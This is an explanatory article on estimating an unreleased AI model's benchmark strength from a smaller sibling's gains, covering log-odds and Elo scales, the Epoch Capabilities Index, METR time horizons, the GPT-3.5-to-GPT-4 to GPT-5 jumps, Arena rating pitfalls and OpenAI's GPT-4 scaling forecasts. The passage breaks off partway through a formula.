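# Estimating an unreleased AI model's strength from its smaller sibling's benchmark gains

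## How a larger model's strength is estimated from a smaller one

AI developers usually make language models in families, with several sizes in each generation. Anthropic has Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest, Google has Flash and Pro, and OpenAI has often added "mini" or "nano" to the names of its smaller models. Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Meta put those counts in the names of its Llama 3.1 models (8, 70 and 405 billion), but most leading developers keep them secret, so outsiders have to infer the order of sizes from names and prices. A larger model costs more to train and run, and it tends to score higher on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models.

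AI companies often release models from the same family at different times. According to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a dated list of model releases, OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025 and the full o3 on 16 April. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight weeks before Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Sonnet 5 about three weeks before Claude Opus 5. Sometimes the larger model comes out first, as GPT-5.4 did, twelve days before GPT-5.4 Mini. Some large models go only to selected customers or are never released. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2024, but no Claude 3.5 Opus followed. When only the smaller model is public, outsiders can test it but can only guess at the larger model's strength, and forecasters and safety researchers would like a numerical estimate.

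### The sibling estimate and the borrowed gap

Call the smaller and the larger model of one generation the small sibling and the large sibling. Write S for the small sibling's score on some test and L for the large sibling's. If the previous generation had both sizes, three of the four scores exist, and the sibling estimate supplies the fourth:

L_new = L_old + (S_new − S_old)

Suppose the old small model scored 140 on some index, the old large model scored 145, and the new small model scores 146. The small model gained 6 points, so adding 6 to the old large model's score gives an estimate of 151 for the new large model.

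People defend this sum in two ways. Some argue that whatever the developer improved between generations (data, training methods, more computing power) it improved for both sizes, so the gain carries over. Others argue that the developer's large model has always stood about so far above its small one, and that there is no reason for the distance to change. These sound like separate reasons, and an observer who finds both plausible may feel doubly confident. But they are one equation with its terms moved around:

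L_new − L_old = S_new − S_old

L_new − S_new = L_old − S_old

If the generation gain (the improvement over the predecessor of the same size) is equal for both siblings, then the size gap (the difference in strength between the siblings) stays constant, and vice versa. Anyone who offers both claims is therefore making the same argument twice.

A borrowed gap works differently. Here the observer takes a distance from some other pair of models, X, and adds it to the new small sibling's score:

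L_new = S_new + (X_high − X_low)

One way to estimate an unreleased model's strength is to take the gap between two other models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and add it to the small sibling's score. This method doesn't require an earlier large model from the same family, so it can be used for a family with no history, but the result depends heavily on which pair is chosen. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 4.1 points above GPT-5 mini, while GPT-5.4 scored 7.2 points above GPT-5.4 Mini (arithmetic from the published scores). The gaps differed even though both pairs came from the same company, seven months apart, with the same naming scheme. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is also harder to interpret because GPT-4 belonged to a newer generation, so the gap includes a generation gain as well as whatever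 the extra size contributed.

Such distances have a more modest use as units. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) propose "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" as a way to make an abstract capability score easier to understand. On their scale, OpenAI's o1-mini, at its high setting, is half a jump above GPT-4. They are only translating a score they already have, and even so they warn that people's intuitions about what a jump means are vague. Estimating a score from a borrowed gap relies more heavily on the distance, because nobody has measured that score.

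The sibling estimate assumes that both sizes gain equally, that all four scores come from the same test settings, that a one-point gain represents the same improvement at any score, and that the new siblings are related to each other in the same way as the old ones. Errors from failed assumptions can cancel out, so a single correct estimate is weak evidence that the method works.

### Percentages and odds

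Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model solves, which is a poor scale for adding one model's gain to another's score because the total can exceed 100%. For example, if the small model rises from 50% to 75% from one generation to the next and the old large model scored 80%, the sibling estimate for the new large model is 80 + 25 = 105%.

The usual fix is to work with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When the small model rose from 50% to 75%, its odds tripled from 1 to 3. The old large model's score of 80% corresponds to odds of 4. If those also triple, they reach 12, which is a success rate of 12/13, or about 92%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so statisticians call this the log-odds scale. The estimate still adds the small model's gain to the old large model's score, but in log-odds instead of percentage points.

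The correction matters most near the ends of the range, as a few more made-up cases show (all figures are arithmetic).

| Small sibling, old to new | Old large sibling | Estimate by plain addition | Estimate by equal change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 10% | 12% | 18.5% |
| 30% to 40% | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 50% to 75% | 80% | 105% | 92% |

The two methods hardly differ in the middle of the range, so adding percentage points works well enough there. On a very hard benchmark, where both siblings score in single digits or just above, plain addition tends to give an estimate that is too low. Near the top of the range it gives one that is too high, and the error is easy to miss when the sum stays under 100.

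The estimate depends on the choice to measure gains in log-odds. Another option is to compare failure rates. The small model halved its failures, from 50% to 25%, so if the large model also halves its own, from 20% to 10%, the estimate is 90%. The estimate also depends on the benchmark's real floor and ceiling. As Ho and colleagues point out, random guessing scores about 25% on a test with four answer options, and errors in a benchmark can keep scores from reaching 100%. If the odds are measured only between a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, the estimate in the main example becomes 94%. With a floor of zero and a ceiling of 95% due to faulty questions, it becomes 90%. These differences are large when expressed as failure rates, since a model that fails 10% of the time fails two thirds more often than one that fails 6% of the time.

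### What an Elo point means

Several measures of AI strength avoid percentages by using Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, which is odds of 10 to 1. The 400 is a convention. According to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of players, and Elo kept that number for a lead that gives roughly a 75% chance.

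The formula is the log-odds scale in different units. A gain of g points multiplies a player's odds against any opponent by 10^(g/400), so the tripled odds in the example above work out to a gain of 191 Elo points. Equal point gains multiply the odds by the same factor at any starting rating. A model that rises from 1500 to 1600 and one that rises from 2500 to 2600 both multiply their odds against any fixed opponent by 1.78.

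Two models that gain the same number of rating points may not have improved equally in other respects. Against an opponent rated 1500, a 100-point gain raises one model's expected score from 50% to 64%, but raises a much higher-rated model's only from 99.7% to 99.8%. The points also don't measure how much harder the problems are that a model can now solve, how much training the gain took, or how useful it is to a user. Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players that produced them, so a 1500 in chess can't be compared with a 1500 on a chatbot leaderboard.

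Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* checked the formula against about 2.1 million games between strong human players. The predictions were fairly accurate, apart from an advantage for White worth about 35 points. But the errors grew with the rating gap, with much weaker players doing somewhat better than predicted. In games between chess programs, by contrast, the stronger program won more than predicted. Rating differences of several hundred points, which are common between generations of AI models, are therefore less trustworthy than small ones, and the chess data don't establish the direction of the error for language models.

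### The measures

A Codeforces rating applies the Elo idea to competitive programming. Codeforces is a website that holds live contests, and it rates its problems as well as its human contestants: a contestant rated 1800 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 1800. Researchers estimate a rating for a model from the problems it solves. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, had a bot submit the model's programs to the site, worked out where the model would have ranked among the human participants of each contest, and then solved for the rating r that fits that rank:

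m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

Here m is the model's rank and r_i is the rating of participant i. Each term is the chance that participant i does better than a player rated r, so the sum falls as r rises, and one value of r makes it equal to m. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) skips the ranking and treats the model as a virtual player that wins or loses against each problem. Such ratings place a model among human competitors, but the number of competitors drops quickly towards the top. In OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o1-preview is rated 450 points above GPT-4o, which moves it from the 11th percentile of competitors to the 62nd. o3 is rated 510 points above a specially prepared version of o1, which moves it from the 98th percentile to the 99.8th.

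An Arena rating reflects which answers people prefer, not necessarily which are more correct. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in May 2023 and later became LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how the operators turn these votes into ratings with Elo's method or the Bradley–Terry model, which relates rating differences to winning odds in the same way.

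A sibling estimate on Arena also combines votes from different months, perhaps a year apart. Voters have become harder to please over time, but apparently not in a way that spoils comparisons between models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had stayed the same. In 2024 the share of votes that rejected both answers as bad rose by 1.9 percentage points a month, yet the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Gaps between models therefore seem to keep their meaning over time better than people's absolute approval does. The same data also suggest how quickly models improved. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of 220 points (arithmetic).

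The ECI puts models on one scale, even if they were tested on different benchmarks, by fitting an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. Epoch AI fixed the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It describes the scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That makes the index the most convenient scale for adding and subtracting generation gains. But its steps are equal because of the assumed shape of the curve. A different curve could leave the ranking of models almost unchanged while stretching some of the distances used in a sibling estimate and shrinking others.

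METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. Horizons grow by multiplication, so the estimate has to use ratios. If the small sibling's horizon doubled from one hour to two, and the old large sibling's was three hours, the estimate for the new large sibling is six hours. The horizon tracks the ECI reasonably well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. By Epoch AI's account, 5 points on the index corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon when the index started.

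### Why the siblings may not move together

Even on a good scale, the two sizes may not gain equally. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company distils its new small model from an unreleased large model, but didn't use distillation in the previous generation. Part of the small model's gain then comes from a narrower gap between the two sizes, so the estimate for the large model is too high. Distilling to the same degree in both generations would avoid this error, but outsiders rarely know whether a company has done so. The estimate can also be too low, because some improvements may show their full effect only in a large model.

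Gains can also differ by subject. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. If a developer concentrates on coding in one model size and on something else in the other, the siblings' gains will be similar on some benchmarks and different on others.

Test settings can change a score as much as a new generation does. Many current models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model computes before it answers, and testers can also allow more attempts or add tools. For example, OpenAI's researchers prepared a version of o1, called o1-ioi, for a programming olympiad. Its Codeforces rating was 1807. The rating rose to 2092 when they discarded every program that failed the problem's public test cases, and to 2214 with their full method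 for choosing among many candidate programs. That 407-point gain, all from the same model, nearly equals the 415-point difference between o1-preview and the finished o1. An observer who compared the old small sibling's score from a plain run with the new one's score from an elaborate run could therefore mistake a change of procedure for a generation gain.

Two scores can both be called a Codeforces rating and still come from different tests. Quan and colleagues allowed eight attempts per problem and left out the hardest division of contests, because most models failed even its easiest problems. OpenAI's researchers tested on that division. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the ECI uses each model's best result on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. Comparing models at their best recorded results is sensible, but a model tested at only one setting has had fewer chances at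 a high score than one tested at five.

The estimate also depends on which models are treated as siblings. OpenAI's sizes were GPT-5.4, Mini and Nano in March 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna in July. The gain at the small size is 9.5 ECI points if Terra is treated as Mini's successor, but 6.9 if Luna is (calculated from Epoch AI's scores). This choice directly changes the estimate for the large model. A larger model can also score lower than its smaller sibling. When Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small on the same day in July 2026, the small one scored 150.2 and the large one 148.7, although the margins of error overlap.

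Release order also shifts the relation, though less visibly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out 12 days after Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude Sonnet 5 came out 24 days before Claude Opus 5. The small sibling went from having slightly more development time than the large one to having slightly less, a swing of 36 days. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the best reasoning models, that swing would amount to about 1.4 points. Release dates are only a rough guide to when training ended, so the true figure could be larger or close to zero.

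The sibling estimate also includes measurement error from three scores. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 extend roughly 2 points to either side. If these errors were independent, an estimate for Claude Opus 5 would have a margin of about 3.6 points, even with the method's assumptions correct. The whole gain from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 was only slightly larger, at 3.7 points. Epoch AI fits all its models together, so some of the error is probably shared and cancels in the subtraction, but the published intervals make it hard to tell how much.

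## GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and whether GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 repeated the jump

The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is a natural reference point because so many people have used both models. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 when OpenAI released it in November 2022, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores for both. The last column of the table, calculated from those scores, shows how much the odds of a correct answer improved.

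| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% | 2.7 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 48.1% | 67.0% | 2.2 |
| GSM-8K (grade-school mathematics) | 57.1% | 92.0% | 8.6 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (grade-school science) | 85.2% | 96.3% | 4.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense about everyday events) | 85.5% | 95.3% | 3.4 |
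| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 81.6% | 87.5% | 1.6 |

GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on every one of these tests, but by very different amounts. If a new small model scores 60% on some benchmark, adding a GPT-3.5-to-GPT-4 jump gives an estimate of 70% with the WinoGrande factor, 80% with the MMLU factor, and 93% with the GSM-8K factor. The GSM-8K scores are also the least comparable, because OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data and prompted GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, a setting it doesn't list for GPT-3.5.

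The most famous result came from the Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test for lawyers in much of the United States. On a simulated version, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 and GPT-3.5 scored 213, which OpenAI put at about the 90th and 10th percentiles of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no documentation for the 90th percentile figure. It roughly matches a chart from a February exam in Illinois, but most February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. GPT-4 scored at about the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 62nd of first-time candidates. Among people who passed, it was near the middle overall and at about the 15th percentile on the essays. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays were graded. GPT-4 clearly improved on GPT-3.5, but the 80-point difference in percentiles exaggerates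 the improvement.

The gain on the bar exam was also unusually large among the exams OpenAI tried. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools, and 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature. An observer who bases an estimate for a new model mainly on GPT-4's bar exam result will expect too large a gap.

### The same jump in votes

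The jump looks more modest on Chatbot Arena, which was started by the research group LMSYS. In May 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) rated GPT-4 at 1274 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI then sold, at 1155. By the Elo formula, that 119-point lead gives GPT-4 an expected score of 66% against GPT-3.5-turbo. Six weeks later, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) rated them at 1227 and 1130, a 97-point lead and an expected score of 64%.

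When voters compared the two models directly, they preferred GPT-4 more often than the rating gap implies. In the May data, according to LMSYS, GPT-4 won 79% of its matches against GPT-3.5-turbo, excluding ties, which converts to a 230-point lead. The ratings count a tie as half a win, which narrows the gap, but ties would have had to make up about 43% of the matches to explain the whole difference. Chance probably explains some of the rest, since the leaderboard had only 13,000 votes for 13 models. In OpenAI's own comparison on 5,214 user prompts, labelers preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time, which converts to a 149-point lead.

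By the end of 2023, the gap also depended on which versions were compared. OpenAI had updated both models in June, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update that December began to rate the versions separately. Among the March versions, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 95 points (1201 to 1106). Among the June versions, it led by only 41 (1153 to 1112), which gives it an expected score of 56%. LMSYS offered several possible explanations for the difference. The mix of voters and prompts might have changed over the summer, the March GPT-4 hadn't faced the newer models, or people might have liked it better. A first batch of 1,000 new votes suggested that the March version was still strong.

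The difficulty of the questions matters too, because a question that is too hard or too easy for both models can't show which one is better. *MT-Bench* is a set of 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 itself marks the answers out of 10. GPT-4 scored 8.99 and GPT-3.5-turbo 7.94, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that their overall win rates in mathematics and coding were similar, because both failed some of the hard questions. LMSYS also noted that plenty of Arena prompts were easy enough for much weaker models to do about as well.

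### What changed besides size

The jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would be a poor guide to the effect of a size gap even if it were measured perfectly, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Its researchers had forecast some of GPT-4's results from much smaller training runs. But OpenAI declined to publish the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety, so outsiders can't work out how much of the improvement came from making the model bigger.

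The contribution of post-training, the stage in which a developer uses human ratings and other feedback to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, is partly known. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice exams before and after this stage, and the two versions did equally well on average, so post-training probably added little to the exam scores. It probably affected Arena votes more, because voters also respond to tone, layout and how readily a model answers, all of which post-training shapes. The causes of the jump, like its size, therefore probably differ from one measure to another.

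People in the field had a rule of thumb that suggested the jump would repeat. The forecaster Wildeford describes it in *GPT-5*, an essay on that model's release. Each half-step in the numbering, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, was supposed to be a tenfold increase in "effective compute". That term counts better training methods as if they were additional computing power. If the rule held and each tenfold increase brought the same improvement, GPT-4.5 should have improved on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5.

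### GPT-4.5

In November 2024, the news site The Information reported that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI then called "Orion", was better than the company's earlier models, but that the gain was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The article, quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, relied on OpenAI employees who had used or tested the model. Some researchers thought Orion wasn't reliably better than its predecessor at certain tasks, and one employee said it might not beat earlier models at coding. Bloomberg reported the same week that Orion had fallen short of expectations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by posting "There is no wall".

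By the rule of thumb, GPT-3 to GPT-4 was a full step and GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is half of one, so a smaller gain was to be expected from a model named GPT-4.5. But OpenAI chose that name late. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said the company had originally intended Orion, the model that became GPT-4.5, to be GPT-5. It was a disappointment measured against that plan, even if it was a reasonable GPT-4.5.

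Dataconomy (2024), also drawing on leaked accounts, reported that Orion reached GPT-4's level after 20% of its training. If Orion's full run used ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, it had already used twice GPT-4's total by then, which makes the result less impressive. But a model tends to do worse in mid-training than after its developer has finished it, so Orion's final result could have been either good or mediocre.

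For a few months, nobody outside OpenAI could check how strong Orion was. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, took the lack of a release as evidence that Orion wasn't dramatically better than existing models. It reasoned that OpenAI, which had just begun charging $200 a month for its best reasoning model, evidently believed customers would pay for strong performance and would have sold such a model at a high price. SemiAnalysis disagreed, arguing that OpenAI was keeping Orion to generate training data for smaller models. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o, its main model at the time.

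OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares the new model with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI ran o3-mini at its high effort setting for most of the tests. The odds, again calculated by arithmetic, compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Odds multiplied by | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 2.2 | 79.7% |
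| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 5.7 | 87.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 2.7 | 15% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 1.3 | 81.1% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 74.4% | 1.3 | not given |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 1.6 | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 1.4 | 61.0% |

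The median factor is 1.6, about half the median of 3.1 for the 2023 results listed earlier. The comparison is rough because the lists are short and contain different tests, but human preferences also suggest a smaller gain. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o between 56.8% and 63.2% of the time, depending on the type of request. Those rates equal 48 to 94 Elo points, compared with 149 in OpenAI's similar comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. Still, a few gains were as large as in 2023. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* reports one from outside OpenAI's list, on the developer Paul Gauthier's Aider coding benchmark, where GPT-4.5 scored 45% and GPT-4o 23.1%. The odds rose 2.7-fold, as they had on MMLU in 2023.

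Whether this was a disappointment depended partly on what people compared it with. On mathematics, science and software repair, GPT-4.5 scored lower than o3-mini, a much cheaper model. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card, which describes the model's safety tests, that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", but deleted the line within hours, according to Kahn. Altman had warned that the model wouldn't "crush benchmarks". The comparison with o3-mini is a poor measure of what the extra size added, though, because o3-mini had been trained in step-by-step reasoning and GPT-4.5 hadn't. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because, like GPT-4.5, it answered without long reasoning, and GPT-4.5 beat it on every test in the table.

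### The argument about shrinking returns

The philosopher Toby Ord took GPT-4.5 as evidence that each tenfold increase in training compute was producing less practical improvement than before. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, people inside and outside OpenAI were astonished, and researchers needed new benchmarks to measure what it could do. He saw nothing similar with GPT-4.5. Ord accepts that the evidence is subjective, but he doesn't think the burden of proof should fall mainly on those who saw a smaller jump.

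Ord's argument is compatible with the scaling laws, which relate a model's size, data and compute to how well it predicts text, because a model can get better at prediction without becoming more useful. He gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Training on more rhymes would keep reducing its prediction error but wouldn't make it much more capable. He argues that models at GPT-4's level had already learned from most published books, so adding ever more web comments might have a similar effect.

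One reply is that training on more ordinary web text may well bring diminishing returns in many uses, but this doesn't show that training in general had stopped improving models. By 2025, developers were putting much of their effort into other approaches, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) and better synthetic data, and useful skills such as software repair were still improving.

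Another reply is that people were comparing GPT-4.5 with stronger models than the original GPT-4. GPT-4o was already considerably better than the GPT-4 of March 2023, and OpenAI may have trained it with several times as much compute. By one guess, GPT-4.5 used only three to four times as much compute as the best models in the comparison. Many intermediate models had also come out since 2023, so users saw the improvement in small steps. The sceptics answer that people who remember the original GPT-4 should still notice if GPT-4.5 is far better, and many of them didn't.

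The compute figures in this dispute are guesses, because OpenAI hasn't published them. The closest official figure is the system card's claim that GPT-4.5 improves on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x", which could mean several things. Kahn reports outside estimates of up to 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 and four or five trillion for GPT-4.5, roughly two to three times as many. Without knowing the actual increase in compute, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the performance gained per unit of added compute. The benchmark results support Ord's narrower observation that the gain over the previous model was smaller than in 2023, but they don't establish how much of the shortfall came from scale.

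### GPT-5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to another mixed reception, but on one prominent measure its gain over GPT-4 was close to GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. Epoch AI compared it with earlier jumps using METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. GPT-5's horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, and GPT-4's had been 36 times as long as GPT-3's.

The newer jump was smaller, with the horizon growing 25-fold instead of 36-fold, but it also took less time, about 29 months instead of 33 or 34. The earlier jump amounts to 5.2 doublings, or one about every six and a half months, and the newer one to 4.6 doublings, or one about every six months. The monthly rate of growth therefore did not slow.

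GPT-4.5 also looks better when judged by its horizon. According to OpenAI's system card, METR tested an early version for a week and estimated a horizon of around 30 minutes. METR measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, which by Epoch AI's ratio puts GPT-4 at about five and a half minutes. From these figures, GPT-4.5's horizon was about 5.5 times as long as GPT-4's. On a logarithmic scale, that gain is a little over half the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and just under half the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, as one would expect from a model numbered 4.5. The GPT-4.5 estimate is rough because METR ran only quick experiments and used agent software tuned for OpenAI's o1.

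METR has since changed its tasks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 table of January 2026 gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, which works out to a ratio of 61. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the ratio could be as low as 49. The older ratio was 36, but it came from a different set of tasks, so the increase doesn't show that progress sped up. Because the gap changes this much when METR revises its method, borrowing it to estimate an unreleased model's strength gives an imprecise result.

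Epoch AI also looked at ordinary benchmarks and found dramatic gains in both periods. It couldn't use the same tests for both, because by the time GPT-5 came out, models scored close to 100% on most of the benchmarks on which GPT-3 had scored anything meaningful. For each period, it chose tests that were widely cited at the time and that the older model struggled with, and it compared gains in percentage points. Epoch AI calls this approach naive. Choosing tests that the older model did badly on also makes a large gain more likely in both periods. For some tests, Epoch AI had no results for the original GPT-4 and used later, probably better versions, so the true gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may be somewhat larger than reported.

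Wildeford was less enthusiastic but reached a compatible conclusion, calling GPT-5 an incremental step almost exactly on existing trends. He had predicted a METR horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR's result was slightly below his central forecast and well inside the range. But GPT-5 scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified and did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who tests new models, noticed no improvement in mathematical work.

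These accounts differ mostly in which models they compare GPT-5 with. Epoch AI compared it with GPT-4, which was more than two years old. Most users and reviewers compared it with o3 and competing models from the previous few months, and the improvement over those was small. Wildeford thinks o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, most deserved the name GPT-5 because it came closest to a real change of method. GPT-5 would have looked like a far greater advance if OpenAI had released nothing between it and GPT-4.

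GPT-5 weakens the idea that these jumps measure the effect of size. By the rule of thumb, GPT-5 should have used about ten times as much effective compute as GPT-4.5. Wildeford doubted that OpenAI had enough hardware for this, and because GPT-5 answered quickly, he suspected that OpenAI had built it on a smaller model such as GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5 had a horizon more than four times as long as GPT-4.5's with less training compute, and the gain would have come largely from reinforcement learning and from letting the model reason for longer. In that case, adding the GPT-4-to-GPT-5 gap to a small sibling's score assumes that the large sibling benefits from a similar change of method, but the small sibling may already have had that benefit.

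### Why Arena gaps travel badly

Arena ratings are a convenient source for a borrowed gap because almost every well-known chatbot has one on the same scale, but they come from votes and can rank models differently from knowledge exams. In the table LMSYS published in June 2023, Anthropic's small Claude Instant was rated 26 points above GPT-3.5-turbo, even though it scored 61.3% on MMLU and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 70.0%.

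Wildeford argues that the problem has grown as models have improved. GPT-5 led the Arena by only a small margin over Google's Gemini, and he thinks the typical voter can no longer tell a good model from a great one, because typical requests don't challenge either. If he is right, the same difference in ability now produces a smaller gap in ratings than it did in 2023. Chen and colleagues found steady gaps in 2024, but stronger models have come out since, and the finding doesn't show whether voters can tell those models apart.

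A company's testing practices can also raise its models' ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Arena's operators let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because some will score higher by chance. If the measured ratings of 27 identical models have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points above the average, or a fifth of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in June 2023. If a developer tested the new small model this way but entered the old one only once, the full error carries over to the estimate for the larger sibling.

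Developers also differ in how many Arena prompts and votes they can use for training. By the paper's estimates, Google's models received 19.2% of all votes and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%. In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, an offline test built from the same kinds of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Converted to Elo, that gain would be about 200 points, twice the GPT-3.5-to-GPT-4 gap of June 2023. The experiment shows that a model can improve a great deal on Arena-style prompts without a new generation or a larger size. It doesn't show that any company has trained on Arena data at this scale, and it measured performance on ArenaHard rather than on the Arena itself.

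Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena. Cohere began the study after noticing that voters saw one of its models less often than rival models. The paper discloses this, and much of its evidence comes from public vote records. The study covers January 2024 to April 2025, well after LMSYS published the first GPT-4 ratings. Adding the 2023 gap to a recent Arena rating therefore mixes two pools of voters and opponents, and developers have had years in between to learn what voters reward.

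## Predictions from smaller models in the same family: GPT-4, BIG-bench, Sloth and BenchPress

An estimate can draw on much more than the scores of two siblings. A model's developers are best placed to make one, because they know how much data and computing power went into the model and can train small models to see how results change with scale. OpenAI did this before it finished GPT-4. Academic researchers have tried similar forecasts with models whose sizes are public, and two researchers at Microsoft built a method that needs only benchmark scores.

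### OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4

A training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted methods whose results it could forecast from cheaper runs. Its first forecast was of the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). OpenAI trained a series of smaller models in the same way as GPT-4 and fitted this curve to their results:

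L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because no model can predict text perfectly. Each small model used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss matched it closely. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which wasn't in the training data.

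Over such a distance, the constant c makes a large difference. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the irreducible loss is 1 and that the rest of the loss halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. A model with a millionth of the full compute has a loss of 2.6, one with a ten-thousandth has a loss of 1.8, and the full model has a loss of 1.2. A forecaster who left out c would assume that the whole loss keeps shrinking by the same proportion, and would predict 0.86 for the full model. Both curves fit the two small runs exactly, so those runs alone aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

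Few users care about the loss itself, so OpenAI also made forecasts for HumanEval, the benchmark of short Python programs. This time the small runs used up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve was

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

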